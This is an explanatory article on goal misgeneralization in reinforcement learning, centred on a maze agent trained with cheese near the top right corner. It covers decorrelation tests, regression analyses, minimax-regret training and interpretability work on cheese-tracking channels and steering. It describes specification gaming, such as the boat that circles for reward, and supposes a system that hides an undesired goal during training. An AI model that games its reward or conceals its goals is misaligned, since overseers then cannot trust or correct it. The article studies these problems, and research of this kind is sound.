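# Which goal did the agent learn? Tests that separate a proxy from the intended goal, and evidence from inside the network

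## Proxies, intended goals and how a test tells them apart

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. For example, a simulated mouse is trained in a maze where the cheese is always in the top right corner, and it becomes very good at getting there. Its designers wanted it to go to the cheese, but it may have learned to go to the top right corner wherever the cheese is. Nobody will notice the difference as long as the cheese stays in that corner.

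The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to pursue, here reaching the cheese. A *proxy* is a feature or outcome that accompanied the intended goal in training but may not do so elsewhere, here the corner. The *behavioural objective* is the goal the system appears to optimise, judging by its actions. Researchers can investigate a trained system's goal by putting it in environments where the candidate goals call for different actions, or by examining the neural network that picks the actions.

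### What the training record leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an *agent*, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation of its environment (in the maze, a picture of the layout), takes an action (a step in some direction) and receives a number, the reward. The sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*. Designers write the *reward function*, the rule that sets the reward for each event. For example, a maze designer might give ten points for reaching the cheese and nothing for anything else. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. In current systems the policy is usually a *policy network*, a neural network that takes in an observation and gives a probability for each action.

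This procedure uses observations, actions and rewards, without an explicit goal. When the cheese always lies in the corner, a cheese-seeking policy and a corner-seeking policy take the same steps and earn the same reward, so more episodes of this kind would not tell them apart. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on other data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the network's random starting parameters, and on inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others.

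An agent can learn a proxy even when it overlaps imperfectly with the intended goal during training. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and then ran it for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, more than an agent trained on 200-step episodes did. The short episodes did contain evidence that shields were not the goal, since the agent sometimes got reward for apples and never for shields, but a shield-collecting policy still scored well enough there. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters,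 behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, relate the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Following Amin and Singh, they distinguish two reasons why an observer may be unable to tell reward functions apart. Some can't be separated by any observation of behaviour, as when every reward is doubled and the best policy stays the same. Others are indistinguishable only because the observer hasn't watched the agent in situations where they would call for different behaviour. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner are goals of this second kind. A *decorrelation test* can separate them by putting the agent in an environment, unseen in training, where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions, such as a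 maze with the cheese moved away from the corner.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

A system can also do the wrong thing because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers gave an agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it circled, hitting the same blocks, instead of finishing the race.

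Langosco and colleagues separate such cases from goal misgeneralization by how the unintended behaviour scores on the training reward. In *specification gaming*, the designers have misspecified the reward, and the unintended behaviour scores well on it. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, where its behaviour would score poorly on the training reward. The circling boat collects plenty of reward under the rule its designers wrote. A mouse that runs past the cheese to an empty corner collects none, although its reward rule was correct.

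The word "competent" excludes *capability failures*, in which the agent's skills break down. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed this bot around every obstacle and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe that reward. It did worse than if its skills had failed, since standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

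The distinction also matters for fixing an agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned estimate of what is rewarding. Better predictions would make the agent less clumsy, but if its reward estimate is wrong, they would also make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

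The two labels can both apply to the same case, since designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly from it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this combination as entirely possible. The border between the labels also depends on what counts as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, so by their definition a designer who always puts the cheese in one corner has made a specification error.

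### Agents and devices

Before we can say that an agent pursues the wrong goal, we need grounds for saying that it pursues a goal at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) proposes a way to measure this, starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by mechanism and others by purpose. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more simply than a desire to reach the ground, which would leave the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a strong Go program, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The paper compares the probability that a system is an *agent*, described by the function it optimises, with the probability that it is a *device*, described directly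 as a rule from inputs to outputs.

Langosco and colleagues build their definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison. Write τ for a trajectory, R for a possible reward function and d for a possible device, that is, a fixed policy with no goal behind it. The probability of the trajectory under each kind of explanation is a weighted sum over all the candidates:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over reward functions R

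P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over devices d

P(R) and P(d) are priors, the weights that an observer gives each candidate before seeing any behaviour. P(τ | d) is simply the chance that the policy d produces the trajectory. For P(τ | R) there are several choices. A popular one makes a trajectory exponentially more probable the more reward it earns under R. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, it earns low reward and its trajectories are on average more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, a probability for each candidate goal in the light of the behaviour:

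P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R)

The definition thus returns a ranking of possible behavioural objectives, in which one may stand far ahead or several may tie.

To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues computed these sums on a 20 by 20 grid, where an agent can step up, down, left or right. Each candidate goal was a single square, and all squares had equal prior weight. An agent took a best move towards its goal except when it slipped, and the calculation averaged over every possible rate of slipping. A device reacted only to the type of square in front of it. The table gives the results for four kinds of trajectory. Lower numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation, and the last column gives the probability that the trajectory came from an agent, starting from even odds.

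| Trajectory | What it does | −log P(τ given agent) | −log P(τ given device) | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Shortest path to the goal in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual square, though the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random steps from a new start, joining the one memorised route if it crosses it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
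| Robust | Shortest path to the goal wherever it lies | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The capability failure was classified as a device rather than an agent, with odds of roughly 14 to 1. Similarly, Orseau and colleagues had earlier found a probability of 0.08 that a system moving at random for 100 steps was an agent. The misgeneralizing and robust trajectories correctly have the same score in the last column, because both head efficiently for a square. Only the reward and the posterior over goals can show that the misgeneralizing trajectory heads for the wrong one.

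Langosco and colleagues generated all four kinds of trajectory by rule, without using a trained network, and designed the misgeneralizing kind to match what their maze agents had done when the cheese moved. The result therefore shows only that the formula sorts clear cases correctly. It does not show how well the formula would work on the less regular behaviour of a trained policy.

Langosco and colleagues note that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. A natural way to estimate P(τ | R) is to train a fresh agent on each candidate reward and record how often it produces the trajectory, but this is already infeasible in practice. They add that the division into agents and devices fits awkwardly with systems made of several agents. The prior is perhaps the more fundamental problem. On a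 grid, the candidate goals are the squares. For an agent that works from images or text, somebody has to list the candidates, and a goal missing from the list gets no probability, however well it would explain the behaviour.

Shah and colleagues avoid the calculation with a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model that is capable of the intended goal behaves, in the new setting, in a way that is consistent with some other goal and inconsistent with the intended one. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well, though they call this account of capability provisional. Langosco and colleagues' definition lacks the capability condition, which classes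 a model that could not have pursued the intended goal as a capability failure. Neither definition requires the network to contain anything that represents a goal.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a decorrelation test changes the odds. Suppose the mouse meets a series of junctions with two exits each and, whatever its goal is, takes the exit that better serves that goal nine times in ten. This is a simple version of the mostly-optimal agent that Orseau and colleagues use.

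With the cheese in the corner, "seek cheese" and "seek corner" lead to the same exit at every junction. Under either goal, the mouse takes that exit with probability 0.9 and slips with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the behaviour under one goal divided by its probability under the other, is therefore 1. It is still 1 after fifty junctions, so the observer's belief about which goal the mouse has doesn't change.

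Moving the cheese creates some junctions where one exit leads towards it and the other towards the corner. At these junctions, taking the exit to the corner has probability 0.9 under "seek corner" and 0.1 under "seek cheese", a ratio of 9 to 1. If the slips are independent, the ratios multiply, so three such choices give 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If the mouse instead turns twice to the corner and once to the cheese, the ratio is only 9 to 1.

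How much these figures should change an observer's mind depends on the assumed slip rate and the observer's prior odds. With a slip rate of one in four, each choice favours the corner by 3 to 1, and three choices favour it by 27 to 1. With a slip rate of one in ten, three choices favour the corner by 729 to 1, so an observer who thought cheese-seeking a hundred times likelier before the test would end up at about 7 to 1 for the corner.

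More choices of this kind cannot separate goals that lead the agent to the same exits. A third candidate, "go as far up and to the right as the maze allows", leads to the same exits as "seek corner" at all three junctions. Its likelihood ratio is therefore also 729 to 1 against the cheese goal, but 1 against "seek corner". If all three goals began with equal weight, the cheese goal ends with less than 0.1% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally. To choose between those two, the experimenter needs a maze in which they lead to different exits.

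### Looking inside the network

Better mazes would not always be enough. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs can run on very different computations. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) imagine an advanced system that has an undesired goal and knows its designers would penalise it for acting on that goal, so in training it would behave just like the system they wanted.

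The alternative is to examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from those numbers. For the mouse, they would record activations in many mazes, label them with the position of the cheese, and test whether the probe can predict that position in mazes it was not trained on. If it can, the activations contain the information, but this does not show that the network uses it. Because the cheese is visible in the picture, a probe may well be able to read its position even in the network of a mouse whose only goal is to reach the corner. Barez and colleagues accordingly accept "this property is encoded" as a conclusion from a probe, but not "the model uses this property".

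Even the weaker conclusion needs a control, because a sufficiently complex probe can get good results by exploiting noise. A common control is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and measure how much better the probe trained on the real labels does.

Evidence of use comes from interventions. In *activation patching*, or resampling, researchers replace some of the activations in one run with those from a run on another input, and see whether the behaviour changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter:

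1. runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations;
2. runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones;
3. checks whether the answer has shifted from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeats this for the other places of interest.

Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift points to where the network handles the landmark rather than other features, such as the sentence's language.

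Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that either result holds only for the kinds of input in the experiment. If disrupting a component has no effect, the network may still normally rely on it, since some networks have backup components that take over.

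*Steering* changes behaviour by editing activations while the network runs, without retraining. Most commonly, researchers take the average activations on inputs that go with one behaviour, subtract the average on inputs that go with another, and add a multiple of the difference to the network's activations. If this reliably pushes behaviour in the expected direction, it is evidence that the edited activations influence what the network does. Barez and colleagues caution that it is weaker evidence about how they do so, because one edit can disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. An edit that works on one set of inputs may also fail on another.

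## The maze agent when the cheese is moved

Following a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, Langosco and colleagues adapted the game Maze from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. In the original game, a mouse has to reach cheese placed at a random spot in a maze. Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the top right during training, then placed it at random spots for the test.

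### The maze and the training

The mazes lie on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, though many fill only part of it. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

The policy network has about 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which scan an image for the same small patterns at every position. It takes a 64-by-64-pixel image of the maze and gives a probability for each of five actions: a step in one of four directions, or staying put. It has no memory of earlier images, so its output depends only on the current one.

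Langosco and colleagues trained the network for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes. The variety matters because an agent trained on a handful of mazes could memorise sequences of moves and get lost in a new one, which would be a capability failure.

The researchers trained a series of networks that differed only in where the cheese could appear. For a region of size n, the cheese appeared on a random free square in the top-right n by n squares. Langosco and colleagues plot results for sizes 1 to 16. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examine the same series but count fifteen networks, with n from 1 to 15.

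### Two networks that are easy to confuse

With n = 1, the cheese was always in the corner square. When the researchers then placed it at random, this network's mouse ignored it and went to the corner, like the mouse in the earlier example.

As the region grows, the mouse reaches randomly placed cheese more often. But Langosco and colleagues found that it keeps using location as a proxy until the region is quite large, which they call somewhat surprising. When n is 2 or more, the corner is an imperfect proxy even in training, because a mouse that walked to the corner square and stopped there would often miss the cheese.

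Part of the improvement at large n comes from the test becoming more like training. In a full-size maze, a 5 by 5 region covers 25 of the 625 squares, or 4%, and a 15 by 15 region covers 36%. In mazes up to 15 squares wide, a 15 by 15 region covers everything, so the random test is the same as training.

Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network with n = 5. They left the networks with n = 1 and n = 2 out of their comparisons because these did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. With the n = 5 network, the mouse went to cheese outside that area in some mazes and towards the corner in others. The statistics below, and the later work on what happens inside the network, concern this mixed behavior.

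### Decision squares

Only some mazes can separate the two goals, since the cheese may lie on the way to the corner. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner split. Because the mazes have no loops, a mouse that takes the path to the corner can reach the cheese only by turning back.

They drew 10,000 mazes at random and ran the n = 5 network once in each. They discarded the mazes without a decision square, and those where the cheese lay in the top right 5 by 5 squares, as it had in training. This left 5,239 runs.

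The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, or about 3,700. "It seeks the corner" is therefore a poor summary of this network. For a single maze with an unknown layout, the better prediction was that the mouse would reach the cheese.

The remaining 28.6% includes more than trips to the corner. Mini and colleagues note that in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, and one of their examples shows it heading for the top right but stopping short. Their statistics record only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so "did not reach the cheese" includes any other outcome.

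### Predicting when the mouse goes for the cheese

If the mouse chose between the cheese and the corner at random, the layout of the maze would not help to predict its choice. Mini and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. With three measurements x₁, x₂ and x₃, the predicted probability is

P(reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃))

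The method picks the coefficients b that best fit the observed runs. A negative coefficient means that a larger measurement makes reaching the cheese less likely. Mini and colleagues used a version that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful measurements to zero. They fitted it on 80% of the mazes, checked its predictions on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten random splits.

They began with eleven measurements. Ten were distances, counted either in steps through the maze or as a straight line across the picture, between five pairs of landmarks. The eleventh was how far the cheese lay from the bottom left of the grid. Six of the eleven predicted better on their own than the rule "always reaches the cheese", and Mini and colleagues kept three of those for their main analysis:

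| Measurement | Accuracy on its own | Coefficient with all three | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

A regression on the three distances correctly predicts the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. In a thousand mazes, it would be wrong about 176 times and the simple rule about 286 times, so using the distances removes a little under two fifths of the errors. The remaining errors may come from unmeasured features of the maze or from chance, since the mouse samples each action from the network's probabilities and might behave differently on a second run of the same maze.

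All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese is closer to the decision square and when it is closer to the corner where it was during training. In the last column, removing distance to the corner lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, while removing either of the other two variables lowers it by less than one point.

### Are the three distances separate influences?

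Many of the measurements are strongly correlated. For example, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886. When measurements are this correlated, a regression can split the effect between them almost arbitrarily, and a coefficient may even have the wrong sign.

Mini and colleagues measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one measurement's variation that the other measurements predict. Values above 4 are a common warning sign, and all six of their predictive measurements were above that level. Two had values of about 108, so the others predicted 99% of their variation. These two were the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the corner region, which are nearly the same thing.

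They replied by checking how stable the signs of the coefficients were. Each of the six distances had a negative coefficient when fitted on its own, as expected if distance discourages the mouse. They then fitted all six together on 2,000 random splits of the data, and fitted 200 random subsets of the six. They report that only the coefficients of the three distances in the table never changed sign, and they ask readers to rely on the signs of the coefficients, not their sizes. Using all six distances would have raised the accuracy only to 84.1%.

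Two of the three measurements hold up better than the third, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Its published coefficient is −0.516 in the regression on three measurements but +0.523 in the regression on six. Unless one of the signs is a misprint, this is the kind of flip the check was meant to rule out. Mini and colleagues say that their conclusions held on a second set of 10,000 mazes, but Grietzer and Turner, two of the coauthors, have separately noted that in that set this distance added no accuracy beyond the other two measurements.

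Mini and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the regression for every n from 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes each. The distance from the cheese to the corner and the number of steps to the cheese both had negative coefficients in all thirteen networks. The straight-line distance to the cheese had a negative coefficient in nine networks, zero in three and a positive one in the network with n = 14.

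The step count could predict failure for a reason unrelated to the mouse's goal, because a mouse that sometimes takes a wrong step is less likely to complete a long path than a short one. If it took the right step 99% of the time and a single wrong step made it fail, it would complete a 10-step path 90% of the time and a 50-step path only 61% of the time.

Mini and colleagues compared mazes in which the straight-line distances between the decision square, the cheese and the corner were the same, but the path to the cheese was longer in one. From the probabilities that the network gave to each action at each square, they found that the mouse was far less likely to head for the cheese when the path was longer. Slips further along the path cannot explain this difference, because the network sets the probabilities at the decision square before the mouse takes any later steps. This tests the effect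 directly, although they illustrate it with a pair of mazes and do not measure it over thousands. They say they are strongly confident that the number of steps influences the decision, and are more cautious about the straight-line distance.

The weaker claim, that straight-line distance has an effect of its own, matters for what kind of goal the mouse has. The training method values a reward slightly less for each step it takes to reach. The mouse can't walk through walls, so if it planned ahead it would care about the number of steps and not the straight-line distance. If straight-line distance does have its own effect, the sight of cheese nearby draws the mouse even when the path there is long. Mini and colleagues describe its pursuit of the cheese as "perceptually activated". The evidence that the number of steps and closeness to the corner matter does not depend on the weaker claim.

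### One goal or several?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the n = 5 network pursues several goals, including reaching the cheese and reaching the top right, and that the maze determines which one prevails. They also looked inside the network and found parts that track where the cheese is.

Alexander Turner, who supervised the study, argues from the training setup that the network learned several partial goals, each stronger in situations like those in which it had led to reward, rather than one wrong goal that fits the training data. The usual explanation is that several goals earn full reward in training and the agent happens to learn the wrong one. In his view, this works for n = 1, where the cheese is always in the top right square, but not for n = 5, where a mouse that reaches the top right 5 by 5 squares earns nothing until it finds the cheese among them. If training simply selected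 whatever earns the most reward, and the network's biases only broke ties, the mouse should have learned to always go to the cheese.

The first half of the argument seems right. "Go to the corner region" doesn't fully describe what the training rewarded, and it doesn't describe what the mouse does in the test. The inference that the agent learned several goals is less secure, because a single rule could have done nearly as well in training: go up and to the right, and take the cheese when you are near it. In a 5 by 5 region the cheese is never far from the corner, so this rule would find it almost every time. The mouse would sometimes take a detour because the path to the cheese branched off earlier. But the discount is only 0.1% per step, so a ten-step detour would reduce the reward by about 1%, and training does little to correct a mistake that small.

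One can describe this rule as two goals with a switch between them, or as one rule with two parts. The regression cannot tell the two descriptions apart, since both make nearby cheese more attractive. It can, however, count against a simpler account, in which the mouse assigns one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, discounts each by the number of steps, and walks to whichever is worth more:

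- At a discount of 0.1% per step, a goal 50 steps away keeps 95% of its value. Differences in path length would tip the choice only when the two values were almost equal to begin with.
- The distance to the corner should matter as much as the distance to the cheese. Yet the number of steps from the decision square to the corner predicted the outcome with 70.9% accuracy, slightly worse than always predicting the cheese, while the number of steps to the cheese reached 75.4%.

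The second comparison is only suggestive, because accuracy is a crude measure when one outcome is much more common than the other. A measurement can have a real effect, such as lowering the chance of reaching the cheese from 80% to 60%, without changing the accuracy, because the best guess is still that the agent reaches the cheese.

The regression also has one outcome per maze, so it cannot show whether the mouse keeps the same goal from start to finish. A mouse with consistent but complicated values could produce the same 5,239 results as one whose priorities change as it walks.

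The more practical objection is that the mixed behaviour may be a product of a narrow training region. The cheese never lay in the lower left of a large maze, so training never rewarded the network for seeking it there. If the researchers had scattered the same number of cheese squares over the whole maze, or added a second region at the bottom right, the mouse might have learned simply to find the cheese. On this view, "several context-dependent goals" describes an agent that has only partly learned to seek cheese, and slightly better training would remove the dependence on context. A related objection is that a small network without memory, trained on one simple task, is weak evidence about stronger agents, which might learn to plan a route to a single goal.

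Mini and colleagues' figures for the larger regions partly address the first objection. Even at n = 15, the distance from the cheese to the corner had a coefficient of −1.726, larger in size than the −1.278 for n = 5 in the same comparison. So widening the region did not remove the pull of the corner, although the mouse reached the cheese more often overall. But the wider region is still centred at the top right, so this does not test scattered cheese. Turner himself thought scattering the cheese squares might well produce something closer to a consistent cheese-seeker.

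### Adding levels that separate the goals

The n = 5 training included many mazes that separate "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner square and stop", but few or none that separate it from "go up and to the right, and take the cheese when you are near it". Whether a training level is informative therefore depends on the proxy. Two sets of experiments have measured how many informative levels an agent needs.

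The first experiment used CoinRun, another Procgen game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end during training. When they moved it for the test, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

They then trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the training levels. Even with a share of 2% (2,000 of the usual 100,000 levels), the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. To estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident, the researchers also counted how often an agent would have run into an invisible one. Agents that had never seen a moved coin in training still missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so they were not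 wholly indifferent to it, although their tendency to run right was much stronger.

The second set of experiments tested how small the share can get before training fails. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. Ordinary training optimizes the average reward over the training levels, and if distinguishing levels are rare, doing badly on them hardly lowers that average.

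Their first theorem makes this precise for rewards scaled so that every level yields between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share after deployment, C the reward that pursuing the proxy can lose on one of them, and ε the distance from the best possible average at which training stops. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy is good enough to pass training, pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, and falls short of the best possible result there by more than β × C. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If every level after deployment is distinguishing and C is 0.9, it loses more than 0.9 there. The theorem proves that such an acceptable policy exists, but not that training will find it.

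The proposed remedy changes what training aims for. The *regret* of a policy π on a level θ is the gap between the best achievable return V and the return that the policy gets:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′

*Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst mix of levels an adversary could pick. Against a corner-seeking mouse, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese far from the corner, and the regret is large. Because the policy sees the whole layout, some policy can in principle act optimally on every level and have no regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. This is the paper's second theorem, and it holds however rare the levels that separate the cheese from the corner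 were in the original training mix.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in small grid worlds they built. In one, called Cheese in the Corner, a mouse in a maze earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the proxy is reaching the top left corner. A share α of the training levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, had the cheese away from the corner. They also trained agents on no such levels and on only such levels. They measured each agent's return on 256 distinguishing levels.

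Ordinary training on a fixed mix produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the levels distinguished the corner from the cheese. The threshold was the same in a second game, in which the agent collects keys to open chests. In a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. The 2% found for CoinRun is therefore not a general rule, though the results are compatible because the games, networks and amount of training differ. Training for much longer made the agents slightly more robust in the dish game, so the threshold can vary even within one game.

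The regret-based methods approximate the adversary with a program that stores levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and trains the agent more on those where regret is highest. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods produced cheese-seeking mice when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed far fewer. The most robust version also made small random edits to the stored levels and computed the best possible return exactly. Agents trained with it pursued the intended goal in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

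One of their experiments bears directly on the mixed behaviour of the n = 5 network. They ran trained mice in 122 levels that had the same walls and starting point and differed only in where the cheese lay. This is a cleaner comparison than the regression, in which the walls vary along with the distances. The mice shifted gradually from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese. With a larger share of distinguishing levels, or a better training method, they reached cheese placed in a larger part of the maze. This suggests that the in-between behaviour is a normal stage between the two goals, and it lends some weight to the objection that better training would remove it. The maps show only one of the eight training runs for each setting, so the details may differ between runs.

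In the keys-and-chests game, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past scores. Agents rarely scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates were too low and the method passed over the levels that mattered. Calculating the best possible return exactly avoids this problem, but it requires a solver for each game, which nobody has for most real tasks.

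The results also depend on two assumptions, that the designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in those levels. If the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, replaying stored levels cannot help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could still prevent the failure in that case, but only by letting the edits move the cheese out of the corner. The designers don't have to know in advance that the corner is the proxy, but they do have to build a level generator that can put the cheese elsewhere and a reward function that still rewards the agent for reaching it there.

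## Inside the maze network: cheese-tracking channels and steering

When the mouse ignores cheese in the lower left of a maze, the n = 5 network may be failing to detect it, since it had no cheese there in its training mazes, or it may detect the cheese and still favour the corner. Neither the mouse's path nor the regression on distances can distinguish these explanations, because either would make the mouse less likely to go to cheese far from the corner. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for the part of the network that responds to cheese, then edited it to see whether the mouse would change course.

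### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network has 15 convolutional layers in three blocks of five. Each layer turns its input into a stack of grids called *channels*, and the numbers in the upper left of a channel correspond to the upper left of the picture. Only the layers after the convolutions combine information from the whole maze into a probability for each action.

Mini and colleagues examined the activations after eight convolutional layers, about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers each, or 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that changed when the cheese was absent and found that channel 55 was positive at the cheese's position and negative elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese in a maze editor, the positive patch moved with it. They then looked through all 128 channels and picked out eleven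 that follow the cheese like this.

Selecting channels by eye leaves some doubt about which ones track the cheese. A channel could also track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, just as a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. As a first check, Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero. Across dozens of mazes, this made the mouse reliably but only slightly less inclined to seek cheese, and he saw no other effect. The network therefore uses channel 55, but it must have other sources of the same information.

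Information spreads slowly through convolutional layers, and this layer is only halfway through the network. At this depth, cheese in the top left of the picture can affect only some of the 256 numbers in a channel. In a large maze, an activation near the cheese cannot yet depend on what lies in the opposite corner, so the eleven channels are unlikely to already hold a finished decision between the cheese and the corner.

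### Replacing the channels with those from another maze

The researchers hypothesised that the eleven channels influence the mouse only by encoding the position of the cheese. If so, replacing their values with those from another maze should not change the mouse's behaviour when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however different the walls are. If the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, the mouse should act as though its own cheese had moved there.

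Mini and colleagues tested this on 200 mazes. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

The 11% suggests that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position, since otherwise the replacement would have had no effect. Some of these cases may be near-ties, where a tiny disturbance can change the most probable action.

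The 40% is not a success rate, and several things could keep it below 100%. The new position may lie beyond the same exit as the old one, so the best action stays the same. The other 117 channels may still carry information about the real cheese. For some positions, the mouse would ignore even real cheese. In the researchers' examples, values from a maze with cheese near the top right corner sent the mouse to that spot, but values from a maze with cheese in the bottom right mostly sent it to the top right instead.

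A broader measure gave weaker results. For 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, and ran the same test on eleven other channels chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made almost no difference for the other channels, as expected. It did matter for the cheese-tracking channels, but replacing them had 70% as much effect when the cheese stayed in the same place as when its position changed. By this measure, most of their influence comes from something other than the position of the cheese.

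Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were exactly right, and they suggest two reasons. First, they may have selected channels that strongly influence behaviour in general. Replacing channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while replacing channel 52, chosen at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases. Second, the average counts every square equally, so it could hide a few large changes at squares where the mouse has a real choice. A commenter on their original write-up suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse visits it. The test at decision squares is more relevant to the choice between cheese and corner, but the table is a reason not to call these channels pure cheese detectors.

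### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Copying activations from another maze limits the researchers to signals that some real maze produces, so they also set an activation by hand. They changed a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, left the other 32,767 at that layer alone, and let the network finish its computation. Each position in the 16 by 16 channel corresponds roughly to a position in the 25 by 25 maze, so the researchers could pick a target location by picking which activation to change.

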